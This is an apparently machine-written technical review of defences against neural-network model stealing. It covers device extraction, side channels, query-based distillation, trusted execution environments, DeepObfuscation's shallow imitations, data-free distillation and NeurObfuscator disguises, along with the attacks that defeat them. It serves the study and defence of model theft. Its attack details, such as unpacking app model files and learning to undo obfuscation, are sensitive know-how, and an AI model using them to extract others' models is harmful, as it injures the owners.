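# Changing a neural network's architecture or weights to make it harder to steal

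## What can be stolen from a neural network, and by what route

Model stealing means obtaining a neural network's architecture, its weights or a working copy of its behaviour without permission. Training a good network takes expert design, labelled data and a great deal of computing, most of which a thief avoids. Some owners monitor users for suspicious patterns, some make the network's answers less precise, and some embed a hidden mark so that they can later prove where a copy came from. A smaller group of defences changes the network itself, so that the part a thief can reach is harder to recover or less useful once recovered.

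### How a network computes

A neural network is a chain of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. A layer consists of neurons. Each neuron multiplies its incoming numbers by its own weights, adds up the products, adds a constant called the bias, and applies a fixed function to the sum. In most networks that model-stealing researchers study, that function is ReLU, defined as max(0, x): negative sums become zero and positive sums pass unchanged. For a whole layer the rule fits on one line,

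z = ReLU(Wx + b),

where x is the incoming list, W a table of weights with one row per neuron, and b the list of biases.

The designer chooses the architecture, which is the number, type and size of the layers and how they connect. Training then adjusts the weights over many examples until the outputs are close to the desired ones. Because ReLU consists of two straight pieces, a network that uses it is piecewise linear, meaning that within a small region of inputs where no neuron switches on or off, the output is a linear function of the input. The borders between regions consist of critical points, which are inputs at which some neuron's sum is zero. *A Protection against the Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Chabanne, Despiegel and Guiga, 2020) cites several attacks that use this structure to recover a network's weights and architecture from outside.

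Most image networks begin with convolutional layers. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, the kernel, across the picture and computes the same weighted sum at every position. A 3 × 3 kernel on a colour image has 27 weights, however large the picture, whereas an ordinary neuron connected to every pixel of a 224 × 224 colour image would need 150,528. The convolutional layers form the feature extractor, which turns pixels into features, and a final layer, the classifier, uses those features to assign the picture to a class. Xu, Su and colleagues (2018) observe in *DeepObfuscation* that modern image networks have nearly identical classifiers and differ mainly in the feature extractor. GoogLeNet's blocks, for instance, run four convolutional sequences side by side and join the results, while ResNet's blocks add the output of a short branch to that of a longer one.

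### Architecture, weights and behaviour

A competitor may want only the architecture. Someone who learns how GoogLeNet arranges its blocks can build the same blocks and train them on other data for another task, without any of the original weights.

The weights are worth stealing even when the architecture is public, because they save the thief training. Xu and colleagues took a GoogLeNet trained on CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs in ten classes, replaced its last layer and continued training it on the hundred classes of CIFAR-100. It reached 67.95% accuracy, compared with 58.49% for the same architecture trained from scratch. The advantage was larger when data was scarce. On a dataset with 500 labelled images per class, a ResNet that started from existing weights reached 77.94%, compared with 58.67% from scratch.

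Behaviour is the loosest target, because the thief wants only a surrogate model, a copy that gives similar answers but need not resemble the original inside. In one well-known attack, Knockoff Nets, the original classified 78.8% of images correctly and the surrogate 76.2%. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2023), a survey of more than 100 papers on model stealing, distinguishes two measures of success. Accuracy measures how often the surrogate's answers are correct, while fidelity measures how often they match the original's, including its mistakes. Fidelity is the better measure when the thief wants to rehearse further attacks on the surrogate.

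A thief who has both the architecture and the weights also has the network's behaviour, but copying the behaviour does not necessarily reveal the architecture and weights. Many attacks on weights require the attacker to know the architecture already, so a thief may steal the architecture first and then the weights, using more than one route.

### Device access

The most direct route is to read the model from the files or memory of a machine the thief controls. App makers usually ship a model as a separate file inside the app package. *ModelObfuscator* (Zhou, Grundy and colleagues, 2023) describes how an attacker can download the app, unpack it with an off-the-shelf tool and take out the file. Encrypting the file protects it only until the app runs, because the processor needs the weights in readable form. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (2020) presents ModelXtractor, a deliberately simple tool that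 exports the model from memory after the app has decrypted it on the attacker's own phone.

Models deployed on phones and other small devices remain badly exposed to theft. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 61 papers published between 2019 and 2025 on attacks against these models and defences for them. One team in the review searched more than 200,000 Android apps and extracted 16,500 models. Another built DeMistify, a tool that finds the model in an app and generates scripts to run it through the app's own code, bypassing any licence check. DeMistify succeeded with 1,250 of 1,511 popular apps, although some used encryption or scrambled code.

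Many phone models come in a format called TFLite, which leaves out what is needed for further training, and some developers have treated that as protection. A tool called REOM converted 92.6% of 244 real TFLite models back into an ordinary editable format. Attackers who used the converted copies to craft inputs that fool the models succeeded 89.03% of the time, compared with 10.23% without the copies. However, the Android study also found that methods for reading models out of memory or through side channels worked on a test bench but often failed on real apps, while plain unpacking was dependable.

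### Side channels

A side channel is a physical or timing trace that reveals what a chip is computing, such as its power use, electromagnetic emissions, memory traffic or the duration of each step. A convolution takes longer than a ReLU, and a large convolution takes longer than a small one, so these durations reveal information about the layers. Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe a timing attack on a phone's graphics chip. The attackers sorted the running times of a network's operations into bins and used them to infer the architecture. They achieved 100% accuracy when the compiler's optimisation level was fixed, and 97.2% when the names of the operations were also scrambled.

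According to Oliynyk and colleagues, attacks that only time the software or observe its use of the processor's cache reveal the architecture but not the weights. Attackers with physical access to the hardware can get both. In the Hermes attack, Zhu and colleagues intercepted unencrypted traffic on the PCIe bus, which connects a computer's main processor to its graphics chip, and rebuilt networks with the same architecture and weights as the originals.

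### Query access and knowledge distillation

A thief with query access can only send inputs and see the answers, like any customer of an online service. The early attacks treated each answer as an equation in the unknown weights and solved the system, which took one to four queries per weight. That is practical for a model with a thousand weights but impractical for one with millions. Copying the network's behaviour instead of its weights takes far fewer queries. Knockoff Nets used 60,000 queries against a network with roughly 21 million weights, or about three per thousand weights.

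The cheap method is a version of knowledge distillation, which trains one network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. The trainer records the teacher's outputs on a set of inputs, runs the same inputs through the student, and adjusts the student's weights to reduce the difference. A teacher's output contains more information than a human label. For a photograph of a husky, it might give 90% to "husky", 9% to "wolf" and almost nothing to "lorry", so the student also learns that huskies resemble wolves. An owner can also train the student to match the values in the teacher's hidden layers, but a customer cannot, because those values never leave the server.

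Distillation began as a way of compressing large networks, and the leading AI companies still routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). Anthropic also accuses three laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its model Claude without permission, through more than 16 million exchanges and about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In a joint advisory in September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of copying American models and said they had extracted billions of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write.

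Licensed use and theft involve the same computation, so countermeasures focus on who is querying the model and what answers they receive. The agencies advise companies to look for abnormal accounts and to alter their models' answers subtly when they suspect distillation. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gave early evidence that new methods had cut the amount of data distillers harvested by around 90 to 99%.

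### Trusted execution environments

Encrypting a network's weights in storage does not protect them while they are in use, but a trusted execution environment (TEE) can. A TEE is a hardware-isolated part of a processor whose memory the device's owner cannot read. *DarkneTZ* (2020) explains that even a privileged operating system cannot see inside. ARM's TrustZone, the usual version on phones, divides the chip into a normal world for everyday software and a secure world for trusted programs. Intel's SGX creates protected enclaves on desktop and server processors. If a whole network ran inside a TEE, a thief with access to the device could not copy its weights.

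Two figures explain why early designers rarely tried. In *Bident Structure for Neural Network Model Protection*, Lin, Fang and Shi (2020) wrote that network operations run 50 times slower inside a TEE, and that OP-TEE, a system built on TrustZone, offered 7 MB of secure memory. The memory figure comes from *Confidential Deep Learning* (2019), for which VanNostrand and colleagues ran networks under OP-TEE. The speed figure comes from *Slalom* (2018), in which Tramèr and Boneh compared a network in an SGX enclave, on an ordinary processor, with the same network on an unprotected graphics chip. Much of the gap is due to the difference between the chips and would exist without any protection. Memory was also short on Intel's SGX processors, which reserved 128 MB, while VGG16, a standard image network of the time, needed about 550 MB.

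In data centres the speed penalty has since shrunk to a level most owners could accept, because recent Nvidia graphics chips have their own protected mode. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz, 2025) reports a throughput loss of 4 to 8% on the H100 chip, and less with larger batches. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports 1 to 3% on the newer B200 with careful configuration, and 30 to 40% with unmodified standard software. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports losses of 17.7% and 21.1% for two language models. Configuration probably explains much of the difference between studies.

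On phones, however, running a language model in the secure world is slow and takes a lot of memory. *FlexServe* (2026) reports that the weights of Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, take 7.5 GB even when compressed. The secure world normally cannot use the phone's neural accelerator, and a computation that takes 1.94 seconds on the accelerator takes 30.06 seconds on the main processor in the secure world. Reserving 8 GB for the secure world in advance also cut the throughput of a database running alongside by 43%. Newer systems address both problems. *TZ-LLM* (2025), for example, expands the secure memory on demand and lets the secure and normal worlds take turns on the accelerator.

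A TEE also leaves some routes open. An attacker can still query the model, which returns the same answers as before, and side channels may still leak information. Oliynyk and colleagues describe an attack in which Hua and colleagues recovered a convolutional network's architecture and some of its weights from the memory traffic of an accelerator that kept its data in an enclave.

### Why the weights are never unique

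Talk of stealing "the weights" suggests a single correct set. There is none, as a network with one input and two neurons shows:

f(x) = 3 · ReLU(2x − 1) + 5 · ReLU(−x + 4)

At x = 1 the first neuron gives 1 and the second gives 3, so the output is 3 + 15 = 18. Now swap the neurons. The sum has the same terms in a different order, and the output is 18 again, as it would be for any other input in turn. Next, multiply the first neuron's weight and bias by ten and divide the weight that follows it by ten:

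f(x) = 0.3 · ReLU(20x − 10) + 5 · ReLU(−x + 4)

The first neuron now outputs 10 instead of 1, but the next weight scales its contribution back to 3, so the total is still 18. This works because ReLU(cx) = c · ReLU(x) for every positive c. The equation fails for negative c, which would turn the neuron on for inputs where it had been off.

Both operations are function-preserving, meaning they change the weights but leave every output the same. A layer of 100 neurons has about 9 × 10¹⁵⁷ possible orderings, and each neuron can also take any positive scale factor. A thief who works from queries can therefore learn at most a neuron's signature, which is its incoming weights and bias up to a common scale factor. Signatures are enough to copy the network's behavior, since any consistent choice of scales and order gives a network that behaves like the original. These equivalent versions also make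 attacks harder to score. Oliynyk and colleagues note that researchers commonly judge stolen weights by their numerical distance from the true ones, but this distance means little until the neurons and their scales are matched.

Function-preserving changes appeal to defenders because they don't reduce accuracy or require retraining. But they don't hinder a thief who trains a surrogate on the network's answers, because those answers stay the same. Reordering alone also doesn't stop a thief with device access, who can copy the reordered network and run it. Reordering prevents this only if the owner withholds something, such as the matching order of the next layer, and the model's safety then depends on where that secret is stored.

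### Where changes to the network fit among the defences

Oliynyk and colleagues divide defences into detection and prevention. Detection tells the owner about a theft, past or in progress, and includes watermarks, identifying traits that carry over into a copy, and monitors that analyse incoming queries. Prevention is meant to make the theft fail or the loot poor. Most preventive work perturbs the inputs or outputs of the model. Under the heading "model modification" the survey lists just four works, and it explains them chiefly as protection for a novel architecture. That description suits the first of them better than the rest, because the four have different thieves in mind:

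- Xu and colleagues put a shallow imitation in place of the feature extractor, to stop a thief with device access from learning the design or retraining the weights for a new task.
- Lin and colleagues divide the network between ordinary memory and a TEE, to stop someone who probes the running program from getting all of it, and they state that the method does not prevent theft by queries.
- Chabanne and colleagues insert redundant layers, to hinder the recovery of a ReLU network's weights from queries.
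- Szentannai and colleagues, in *MimosaNet* (2019), use fragile weights and neurons that cancel each other out, to make the network useless to someone who holds the weights and tries to alter them.

The field has since grown, but unevenly. Of the 44 defence papers that Tsiatsikas and colleagues collected, 27 deal with model theft, while only 4 of the 17 attack papers do. The largest group, 15 papers, covers defences that split the network into parts and usually shield some of them in a TEE. Another 8 papers cover defences that disguise the network's structure or weights. Only five papers concern language models alone, all from 2024 or 2025.

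## Replacing the network with a shallow imitation

In 2018, Xu and colleagues proposed a way to keep a network's design secret. The owner trains a much simpler network to imitate the feature extractor, replaces the extractor with the imitation, and releases only the result. The researchers named the method DeepObfuscation after code obfuscation, which scrambles software so that it still works but is hard to understand. They assume a thief who has access to the device and may want either the design or the trained weights. The imitation contains no trace of the original layout, and because it is shallow, it should also be bad at learning anything new. The evidence that the method hides the design is much stronger than the evidence that it prevents reuse.

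### Training the imitation

DeepObfuscation trains the shallow network by knowledge distillation, in which a student network usually learns from a teacher's final outputs. Its student instead learns from the output of the teacher's feature extractor, a hidden layer that usually has many more values. In the GoogLeNet that Xu and colleagues used, this layer has 1,024 values, compared with ten final outputs on CIFAR-10, so each picture gives the student more information. The technique comes from FitNets, a 2015 compression method whose students were deeper and thinner than their teachers. A shallow student cannot match the teacher's features as closely, so Xu and colleagues added the true labels as a correction.

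Write T(x) for the features that the teacher computes from a picture x, and S(x) for the student's features. S′(x) stands for the class scores that result when the original network's remaining layers process the student's features, and L for the correct label. Training adjusts the student's weights to minimise

‖T(x) − S(x) + α(L − S′(x))‖,

where the double bars mean the sum of absolute values and α sets how much the labels count. Taken literally, the formula adds a list of 1,024 feature differences to a list of ten label differences, which is impossible. It is best understood as shorthand for two penalties, and in their experiments Xu and colleagues alternated between the two targets. The label penalty matters most when an error in the features changes the final answer. An error that leaves the answer intact adds little to it.

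The owner trains in two rounds, because a shallow network may fail to imitate a hundred layers in one go. Round one replaces the network's blocks one at a time, starting with the block nearest the input:

1. Build a small sequential network with the same input and output dimensions as the block, and put it in the block's place.
2. Freeze all the other layers and train the small network on the original training data, using both targets.
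3. Delete the original block and move on to the next.

This order lets later replacements compensate for errors in earlier ones. After replacing the last block, the owner unfreezes the whole network and fine-tunes it on the labels.

The intermediate network has no parallel branches left, but a thief could still learn from its file how wide the original was at each boundary between blocks, because each student must produce exactly as many features as the block it replaced. In the second round, the owner therefore trains one shallow student to match the final output of the whole intermediate extractor. The only dimensions that remain from the original are the size of the input picture, the number of features that reach the classifier and the number of classes.

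Round one also gives an early indication of whether a shallower network can be accurate enough. If a chain of several small replacements cannot reach the original accuracy, a single shallower network probably cannot either, and the owner needs to add layers or channels.

### Choosing the size of the student

Xu and colleagues chose the student's kernels by working out how much of the image each feature in the original network depends on. They began with an idealised case that can be solved exactly, where convolutional layers follow one another with no ReLU in between.

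Take a row of three pixels, x₁, x₂ and x₃. A layer with the kernel [1, 2] computes two values:

y₁ = x₁ + 2x₂ and y₂ = x₂ + 2x₃.

A layer with the kernel [3, 1] then combines them:

z = 3y₁ + y₂ = 3x₁ + 7x₂ + 2x₃.

A single layer with the kernel [3, 7, 2] gives the same result. In general, if the two kernels have widths h₁ and h₂, and the first moves s pixels at a time, the merged kernel has width h₁ + (h₂ − 1)s. Two 3 × 3 layers that move one pixel at a time therefore cover a 5 × 5 patch.

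The owner can also merge parallel branches. For blocks that concatenate their branches' outputs, like GoogLeNet's, one layer with the combined number of channels can hold all the kernels, with the smaller ones zero-padded to the size of the largest. For blocks that add the outputs, like ResNet's, the owner can add the kernels. Applying these rules repeatedly could reduce any block without ReLUs to a single convolutional layer.

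With a ReLU between the layers, the merged kernel no longer always gives the same output as the two layers. For the row (1, −1, 1), the first layer gives y₁ = −1 and y₂ = 1. The ReLU turns the −1 into 0, so z is 1, whereas the merged kernel gives −2. No other kernel would match the two layers either. With the ReLU, they output 3 for the opposite row, (−1, 1, −1), but a single linear layer that outputs 1 for a row must output −1 for its opposite. Adding a bias doesn't help, because a row of zeros has to give zero, so the bias would have to be zero.

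With ReLUs, the rules therefore give only the size of the patch that the student must cover, and training has to find the weights. For a ResNet block whose features each depend on a 5 × 5 patch, the owner can use one layer of 5 × 5 kernels or two layers of 3 × 3 kernels. If the layers have equal numbers of channels, the two-layer version needs 18 weights for every 25 in the single layer, and it allows an extra ReLU between the layers.

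Xu and colleagues recommended two to four layers per block. They treated pooling, which shrinks the picture, as a convolution of the same size. They put a ReLU and batch normalisation after every convolution. Batch normalisation rescales a layer's values using averages recorded during training, and those averages are useful to a thief.

### Accuracy, size and speed

Xu and colleagues tested the method on versions of GoogLeNet, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 they had adapted to CIFAR-10's small images. DenseNet-121 has more than a hundred layers, but its final imitation had five convolutional layers, as did ResNet-18's. The paper gives both five and six for GoogLeNet's imitation.

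| Network | Version | Accuracy | Size (MB) | Average running time (µs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | Original | 90.83% | 2.51 | 17.85 |
| | After round one | 90.99% | 7.82 | 7.69 |
| | Shipped | 90.92% | 2.49 | 7.01 |
| ResNet-18 | Original | 90.94% | 43.36 | 10.50 |
| | After round one | 91.39% | 26.80 | 6.76 |
| | Shipped | 91.04% | 11.38 | 5.17 |
| DenseNet-121 | Original | 90.14% | 4.24 | 35.53 |
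| | After round one | 90.87% | 8.86 | 8.86 |
| | Shipped | 90.31% | 4.21 | 5.52 |

The shipped versions ran between 2 and 6.4 times faster than the originals, and none was less accurate. ResNet also shrank by 74%. Because it adds the outputs of its branches, it uses more weights for each feature than the other two networks, so there was more to cut. GoogLeNet tripled in size after round one and did not shrink again until round two.

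The small gains in accuracy mean little. GoogLeNet's improvement of 0.09 points amounts to nine pictures in a test set of 10,000. More seriously, the originals were weak. Xu and colleagues' ResNet-18 reached 90.94%, whereas *Beyond Statistical Priors* (He, Chu and colleagues, 2026) lists 95.20% for a ResNet-18 trained on the same dataset. A five-layer student that matches a teacher with 91% accuracy might not match one with 95%. All the pictures in the experiments were also small, at 32 × 32 pixels.

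The experiments also lack a control in which the same shallow network is trained on only the labels, without a teacher. If that network also reached 91%, the secret design would have been worth little for this task, and the owner could have released the simple network from the start.

### What the thief still gets

DeepObfuscation protects the original design by leaving it out of the shipped file. A thief who unpacks the app, times the layers or records the memory traffic will find a short chain of plain convolutions and cannot recover the original's branches from it.

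However, the thief can still run the shipped model. It classifies pictures as well as the original and faster, so it suits someone who wants the same classifier for a rival product. The method also does not hinder theft through queries, because the model's answers are as good as before.

The shallow structure was supposed to make the model hard to retrain for a new task. To test this, Xu and colleagues fine-tuned the originals and their imitations on CIFAR-100 and on STL10, which has 500 labelled pictures per class and mostly the same classes as CIFAR-10.

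| Network | CIFAR-100, original | CIFAR-100, shipped | STL10, original | STL10, shipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 66.5% | 63.59% | 79.15% | 77.95% |
| ResNet-18 | 66.92% | 64.77% | 78.86% | 75.97% |
| DenseNet-121 | 67.16% | 62.91% | 78.45% | 76.90% |

Accuracy fell by 1.5 to 6.3% in relative terms, or 1.2 to 4.25 percentage points. Xu and colleagues described this as an obvious decline, but it compares the thief only with someone who holds the original weights. The value of the theft depends on how the thief would do without any stolen weights. The share of the head start that survives is

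(shipped − scratch) / (original − scratch),

where "scratch" is the accuracy of a network trained on the new task from random weights. Xu and colleagues give that figure for two cases:

- GoogLeNet reaches 58.49% on CIFAR-100 from scratch. The original weights are worth 8.01 points to a thief and the shipped weights 5.10, so 64% of the head start survives.
- ResNet reaches 58.67% on STL10 from scratch. The original weights are worth 20.19 points and the shipped weights 17.30, so 86% survives.

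The fine-tuned originals scored slightly differently in the separate runs quoted in the previous section. Those scores give surviving shares of 54% and 90%. In these two cases, the defence took away less when labelled data was scarce and the new task resembled the old one, which is where stolen weights are most valuable. On STL10, the fine-tuned ResNet imitation even beat the 72.91% that the original ResNet reached with a frozen feature extractor and a retrained final layer.

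These shares are rough because the figures for training from scratch are for the original architectures. A thief who sees only the imitation would more likely train the shallow network or a public one. The stolen weights are worth more than calculated if the shallow network does worse when trained from scratch, and less if the thief can download good pretrained weights for free.

*Identifying Appropriate Intellectual Property Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models* (2023), a review of ways to protect models, rates DeepObfuscation's accuracy and efficiency as demonstrated but its protective effect as only claimed, and leaves its robustness entry blank. For comparison, the designers of another defence in the review aimed for a 20-percentage-point loss of accuracy to make a stolen model useless. The review also repeats the argument that the shallow network cannot learn a similarly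 complex task from scratch, but even if that is true, a thief who has the weights can start training from them.

### Distilling the imitation without data

A thief could also reverse the method, using the shipped imitation to train a deeper network and then adapting that network to new tasks. Xu and colleagues discussed this attack but did not test it. They argued that the thief would need to know a powerful architecture and have good training data. Without the original data, the thief would have to use artificial pictures, such as randomly generated ones.

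The architecture is no obstacle, since ResNet and DenseNet are public. The argument about data was reasonable in 2018, but from 2019 onwards researchers published increasingly good methods of data-free distillation, which uses the teacher itself to produce the training pictures. Shao, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *Conditional Pseudo-Supervised Contrast for Data-Free Knowledge Distillation*, describe a typical version. A network called a generator receives random numbers and a class, such as "dog", and produces a picture. Training then alternates between two steps:

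1. The student trains on the generated pictures to agree with the teacher.
2. The generator changes its weights so that the teacher recognises the intended class but the student and teacher disagree as much as possible. The next pictures therefore concentrate on what the student has not yet learned.

A generator that looks only at the teacher's final answers tends to produce unrealistic pictures with little variety. Batch normalisation gives the thief something better to aim for. Each such layer stores the mean μ and variance σ² of its values on the real training data, and the generator can try to reproduce them by minimising

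Σ ( ‖μ(x̂) − μ‖ + ‖σ²(x̂) − σ²‖ ),

where x̂ is a batch of generated pictures and the sum runs over the layers. The stored values are a rough statistical summary of the private training data. DeepObfuscation's imitations have batch normalisation after every convolution by default, so anyone who can read the file may find the summary in it.

The closest published test uses VGG-11, a plain chain of layers, as the teacher and the deeper ResNet-18 as the student. He and colleagues trained the student without any real pictures, and it slightly outscored its teacher on both CIFAR-10 (92.44% against 92.25%) and CIFAR-100 (71.85% against 71.32%). Shao and colleagues had already beaten the same teacher on CIFAR-100 with 71.56%, and suggested that the student could overtake it because ResNet-18 is the stronger architecture. In He and colleagues' comparison, a method from 2019 reached only 54.16% on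 CIFAR-100 for this pair. A ResNet-18 trained on the real pictures still does better, with 95.20% on CIFAR-10 and 77.10% on CIFAR-100, but a lack of real data no longer stops a thief from moving a model's abilities into a better network.

VGG-11 is only a rough stand-in for DeepObfuscation's imitations. In Shao and colleagues' setup it has about 129 million weights, far more than would fit in the 2.49 MB of the shipped GoogLeNet. The attack has overcome the obstacle Xu and colleagues relied on, at least for small pictures. But neither team fine-tuned the resulting ResNet-18 for a new task, as Xu and colleagues' thief would want to, so how much the attack adds to the thief's head start remains unmeasured.

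An owner could remove the stored averages by folding each batch normalisation step into the weights of the convolution before it, which leaves the outputs unchanged. This would hinder the older methods more than the newest one, which He and colleagues designed for networks that store no such averages. These include vision transformers, which process a picture as a sequence of patches. In place of the averages, the researchers used a language model's descriptions of each class and the assumption that the main object tends to be near the centre of the picture. When one vision transformer taught a smaller one on CIFAR-10, the student reached 93.91% accuracy, compared with 94.01% for the same network trained on real data. The process took 3.36 hours.

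Large and varied datasets remain harder to replace. On ImageNet-100, which has a hundred classes of larger photographs, He and colleagues' ResNet-18 came within two percentage points of the accuracy of one trained on real data. For the full ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, they thought generating as many pictures as the real set contains would take too many resources. A vision transformer trained on 5% of that number reached 36.32% accuracy.

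A thief may not need to read the weights. *ZOPGA-KD* (2026) presents a data-free method that treats the teacher as a black box, and one of its tests distils a ResNet-34 into a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. A thief may also have real pictures, though not the owner's. Pal and colleagues, who copied networks using public images, speculated that their attack would defeat DeepObfuscation. Oliynyk and colleagues pair this defence with no other specific attack. The speculation is plausible because the imitation answers queries about as accurately as the original. Making those answers harder to learn from would require a different kind of training, which a later section covers.

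### Imitations of transformers

Transformers, the networks behind modern language models, mostly stack many layers of the same kind, so they have less unusual structure to hide. The closest counterpart to DeepObfuscation is *Offsite-Tuning* (2023), which has a different purpose. It lets a customer adapt a large model to private data without the owner handing over the full model. The owner sets aside a few layers as a trainable "adapter" and compresses the rest into a smaller "emulator". The customer trains the adapter with the emulator attached, then returns the adapter to the owner, who inserts it into the full model.

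The emulator has to resemble the original closely enough to guide the training, but it must not perform so well that the customer no longer needs the original. According to *PEMA* (2023), the owner makes it by distilling the model to a third of its size, which takes a lot of computation. To compress the model better, *ScaleOT* (2024) scores the layers by importance to decide which to compress, and *GradOT* (2025) produces the emulator without any training.

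Offsite tuning protects the owner because a thief who keeps the emulator and the adapter has only a deliberately inferior model. DeepObfuscation, by contrast, ships an imitation as good as the original, so a thief can use it straight away. But offsite tuning also prevents honest customers from running the good version on their own machines, and it does little to hide the architecture, since the adapter consists of the model's own layers.

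Other papers use distillation before release to hide something other than the layout. *Privacy-Preserving Model Transcription with Differentially Private Synthetic Distillation* (2026) replaces a trained model with a student to protect the private data behind it, and leaves large vision models to future work. *IDEA* (2024) starts with a model that combines three expert networks, only one of them real. The owner distils all three into a single student, matching hidden layers as well as outputs, so that a thief cannot pick out the real expert.

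For phones, tool builders have mostly looked for easier ways to disguise a model than training a new network. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences for AI on mobile devices, describes tools that rename layers, add extra ones, turn the model file into program code or move a small set of secrets into trusted hardware.

### Checks before shipping an imitation

DeepObfuscation makes sense mainly for an owner whose architecture is new and valuable and who can accept that a thief will run the shipped model. Such an owner can look for the known weaknesses before release:

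- Train the shallow network on the labels alone. If it does as well as the distilled version, ship it instead, since it owes nothing to the secret design.
- Distil from the best available version of the original, at the picture size and number of classes that the product needs. Repeat the training from several random starts, so that chance differences do not pass for gains or losses.
- Fine-tune the original and the imitation on several new tasks, including one with few labels that resembles the original task. Compare both with a network trained from scratch and with the best public pretrained network, and calculate how much of the head start survives. Xu and colleagues suggest trying several shallow designs and choosing one that performs well on the original task and badly after fine-tuning.
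- Attack the shipped model with a current data-free distillation method, using a strong public architecture as the student, and then fine-tune the result. Owners will probably have to do this themselves, because, as Oliynyk and colleagues observe, few researchers have studied adaptive attacks in model stealing.
- Open the release file as a thief would, and look for stored batch-normalisation averages, telling layer names and leftover parts of the original network.

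## Disguising the layer structure and locking it with a key

An owner can hide a network's design by releasing a shallow imitation instead, or by adding misleading layers to the original that leave its outputs unchanged. Thieves can read the structure from side channels, the file inside an app, or compiled code, and a disguise that works against one of these routes may do nothing against another. With a lock, a thief can still copy the network, but the copy is useless without a secret.

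### Misleading a thief who watches the hardware

In the usual side-channel attack on an architecture, the thief takes a graphics chip of the same model as the victim's, runs thousands of random networks on it, and records how long each operation takes and how much memory it reads and writes. The thief then trains a predictor to turn such a record into a list of layers, and applies it to a record of the victim's network. Li, He and colleagues (2021) built such predictors in *NeurObfuscator* to design a disguise against them.

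They scored each attack by its layer error rate. This is the number of layers one must insert, delete or replace to turn the thief's list of layers into the true one, divided by the true number of layers. If the network is a convolution, a pooling layer and a linear layer, and the thief's list has two extra convolutions, the rate is 2/3. When the network was not disguised, predictors that used timings, memory traffic and cache counters had error rates of 0.013 or less.

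NeurObfuscator combines eight edits:

| Edit | What it does | What it mainly hides |
|---|---|---|
| Branching | Splits a layer into two or four smaller ones and joins the results | Layer order |
| Deepening | Adds a layer that passes its input on unchanged | Layer order |
| Skipping | Adds a side layer whose weights are all zero | Layer order |
| Selective fusion | Runs steps separately that the compiler would normally merge | Layer order |
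| Layer widening | Duplicates some channels and adjusts the next layer | Layer size |
| Kernel widening | Surrounds a kernel with zeros | Layer size |
| Dummy addition | Adds zeros to a layer's output | Layer size |
| Schedule modification | Divides a layer's computation into chunks of a different shape | Layer size |

The two-neuron network from the first section shows how widening works:

f(x) = 3 · ReLU(2x − 1) + 5 · ReLU(−x + 4)

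Copy the first neuron and split its outgoing weight of 3 between the two copies:

f(x) = 1.5 · ReLU(2x − 1) + 1.5 · ReLU(2x − 1) + 5 · ReLU(−x + 4)

At x = 1 the copies contribute 1.5 each and the last neuron contributes 15, so the output is still 18. The layer now has three neurons, though, so the chip does more work. Adding a layer without changing the output is just as simple. At x = 1 the original neurons output 1 and 3. An added layer that multiplies each value by one and applies ReLU again also outputs 1 and 3, because ReLU doesn't change positive numbers. Anyone who opened the model file would soon notice the duplicates, zeros and ones, so these edits only help against a thief who sees the traces but not the weights.

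The edits are expensive when applied everywhere. Branching one convolution into four adds 38 to 49% to its running time, and a skipping layer adds 70 to 130%. Li and colleagues therefore used a genetic algorithm to choose which layers to edit. The owner sets a latency budget, and the search for a disguise of the layer order then runs as follows:

1. Generate 16 random combinations of edits, each recorded as a list of settings with one entry per layer.
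2. Compile each version, run it on the real chip, and attack the trace with the predictors.
3. Score each version by the thief's error rate and by how closely its running time matches the budget.
4. Combine the settings of the better half, add random changes, and discard the worst candidates.
5. Repeat until the scores stop improving, which took about 20 generations.

The score is

R = E / [ε + ((T − (1 + B)T₀) / T₀)²],

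where E is the average layer error rate, T₀ the original running time, T the new one, B the budget as a fraction, and ε a small number that prevents division by zero. A version that runs well under budget loses points just like one that exceeds it, so the search tends to spend the whole allowance.

With a budget of 2%, the predictors' error rate on a ResNet-18 rose to 2.44, meaning that the thief's list of layers was 44 edits away from the correct one for a network with 18 layers. A separate search disguised the size of a single convolution. The layer had 64 input and 128 output channels, but a predictor estimated 207 and 93. The disguise made that layer take 2% longer to run.

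These results depend on the thief not adapting to the disguise. Li and colleagues trained their predictors on ordinary networks, and the search optimised the disguise against the same predictors that produced the final scores. The tool's code is public, so a thief can generate disguised networks and train predictors on them.

### Learning to remove the disguise

*NeuroUnlock* (Ahmadi, Alrahis and colleagues, 2022) carried out that attack. The researchers generated 2,000 random networks, disguised them with NeurObfuscator, recorded their traces and used a conventional predictor to extract the disguised layer lists. They then trained a translation model on pairs of disguised and original lists, treating each layer as a "word" made up of its type and dimensions. For example, "conv2d 3 64 3 1 1" is a convolution with 3 input channels, 64 output channels and a 3 × 3 kernel.

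On 200 random networks that the translator had not seen, it cut the average layer error rate from 0.62 to 0.2. On four standard networks (VGG-11, VGG-13, ResNet-20 and ResNet-32), the rate fell from 0.64 to 0.31. When Ahmadi and colleagues trained the recovered version of VGG-11 on CIFAR-10, its accuracy came within 1.4% of the original's, though both peaked at only about 70%.

The attack has been less thorough than those figures suggest. The disguises started at an error rate of about 0.6, far below the 2.44 that Li and colleagues reported for ResNet-18. Ahmadi and colleagues also assumed that the thief already knew the layers' dimensions, so they did not test the edits that hide size. But in the same experiments, NeurObfuscator's disguises slowed the four standard networks by 37% on average, so the 2% figure looks like a favourable case.

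A thief who fails to remove the disguise may gain very little. A disguised VGG-11 trained from scratch stayed near 10% accuracy for 30 rounds, which is no better than guessing among ten classes.

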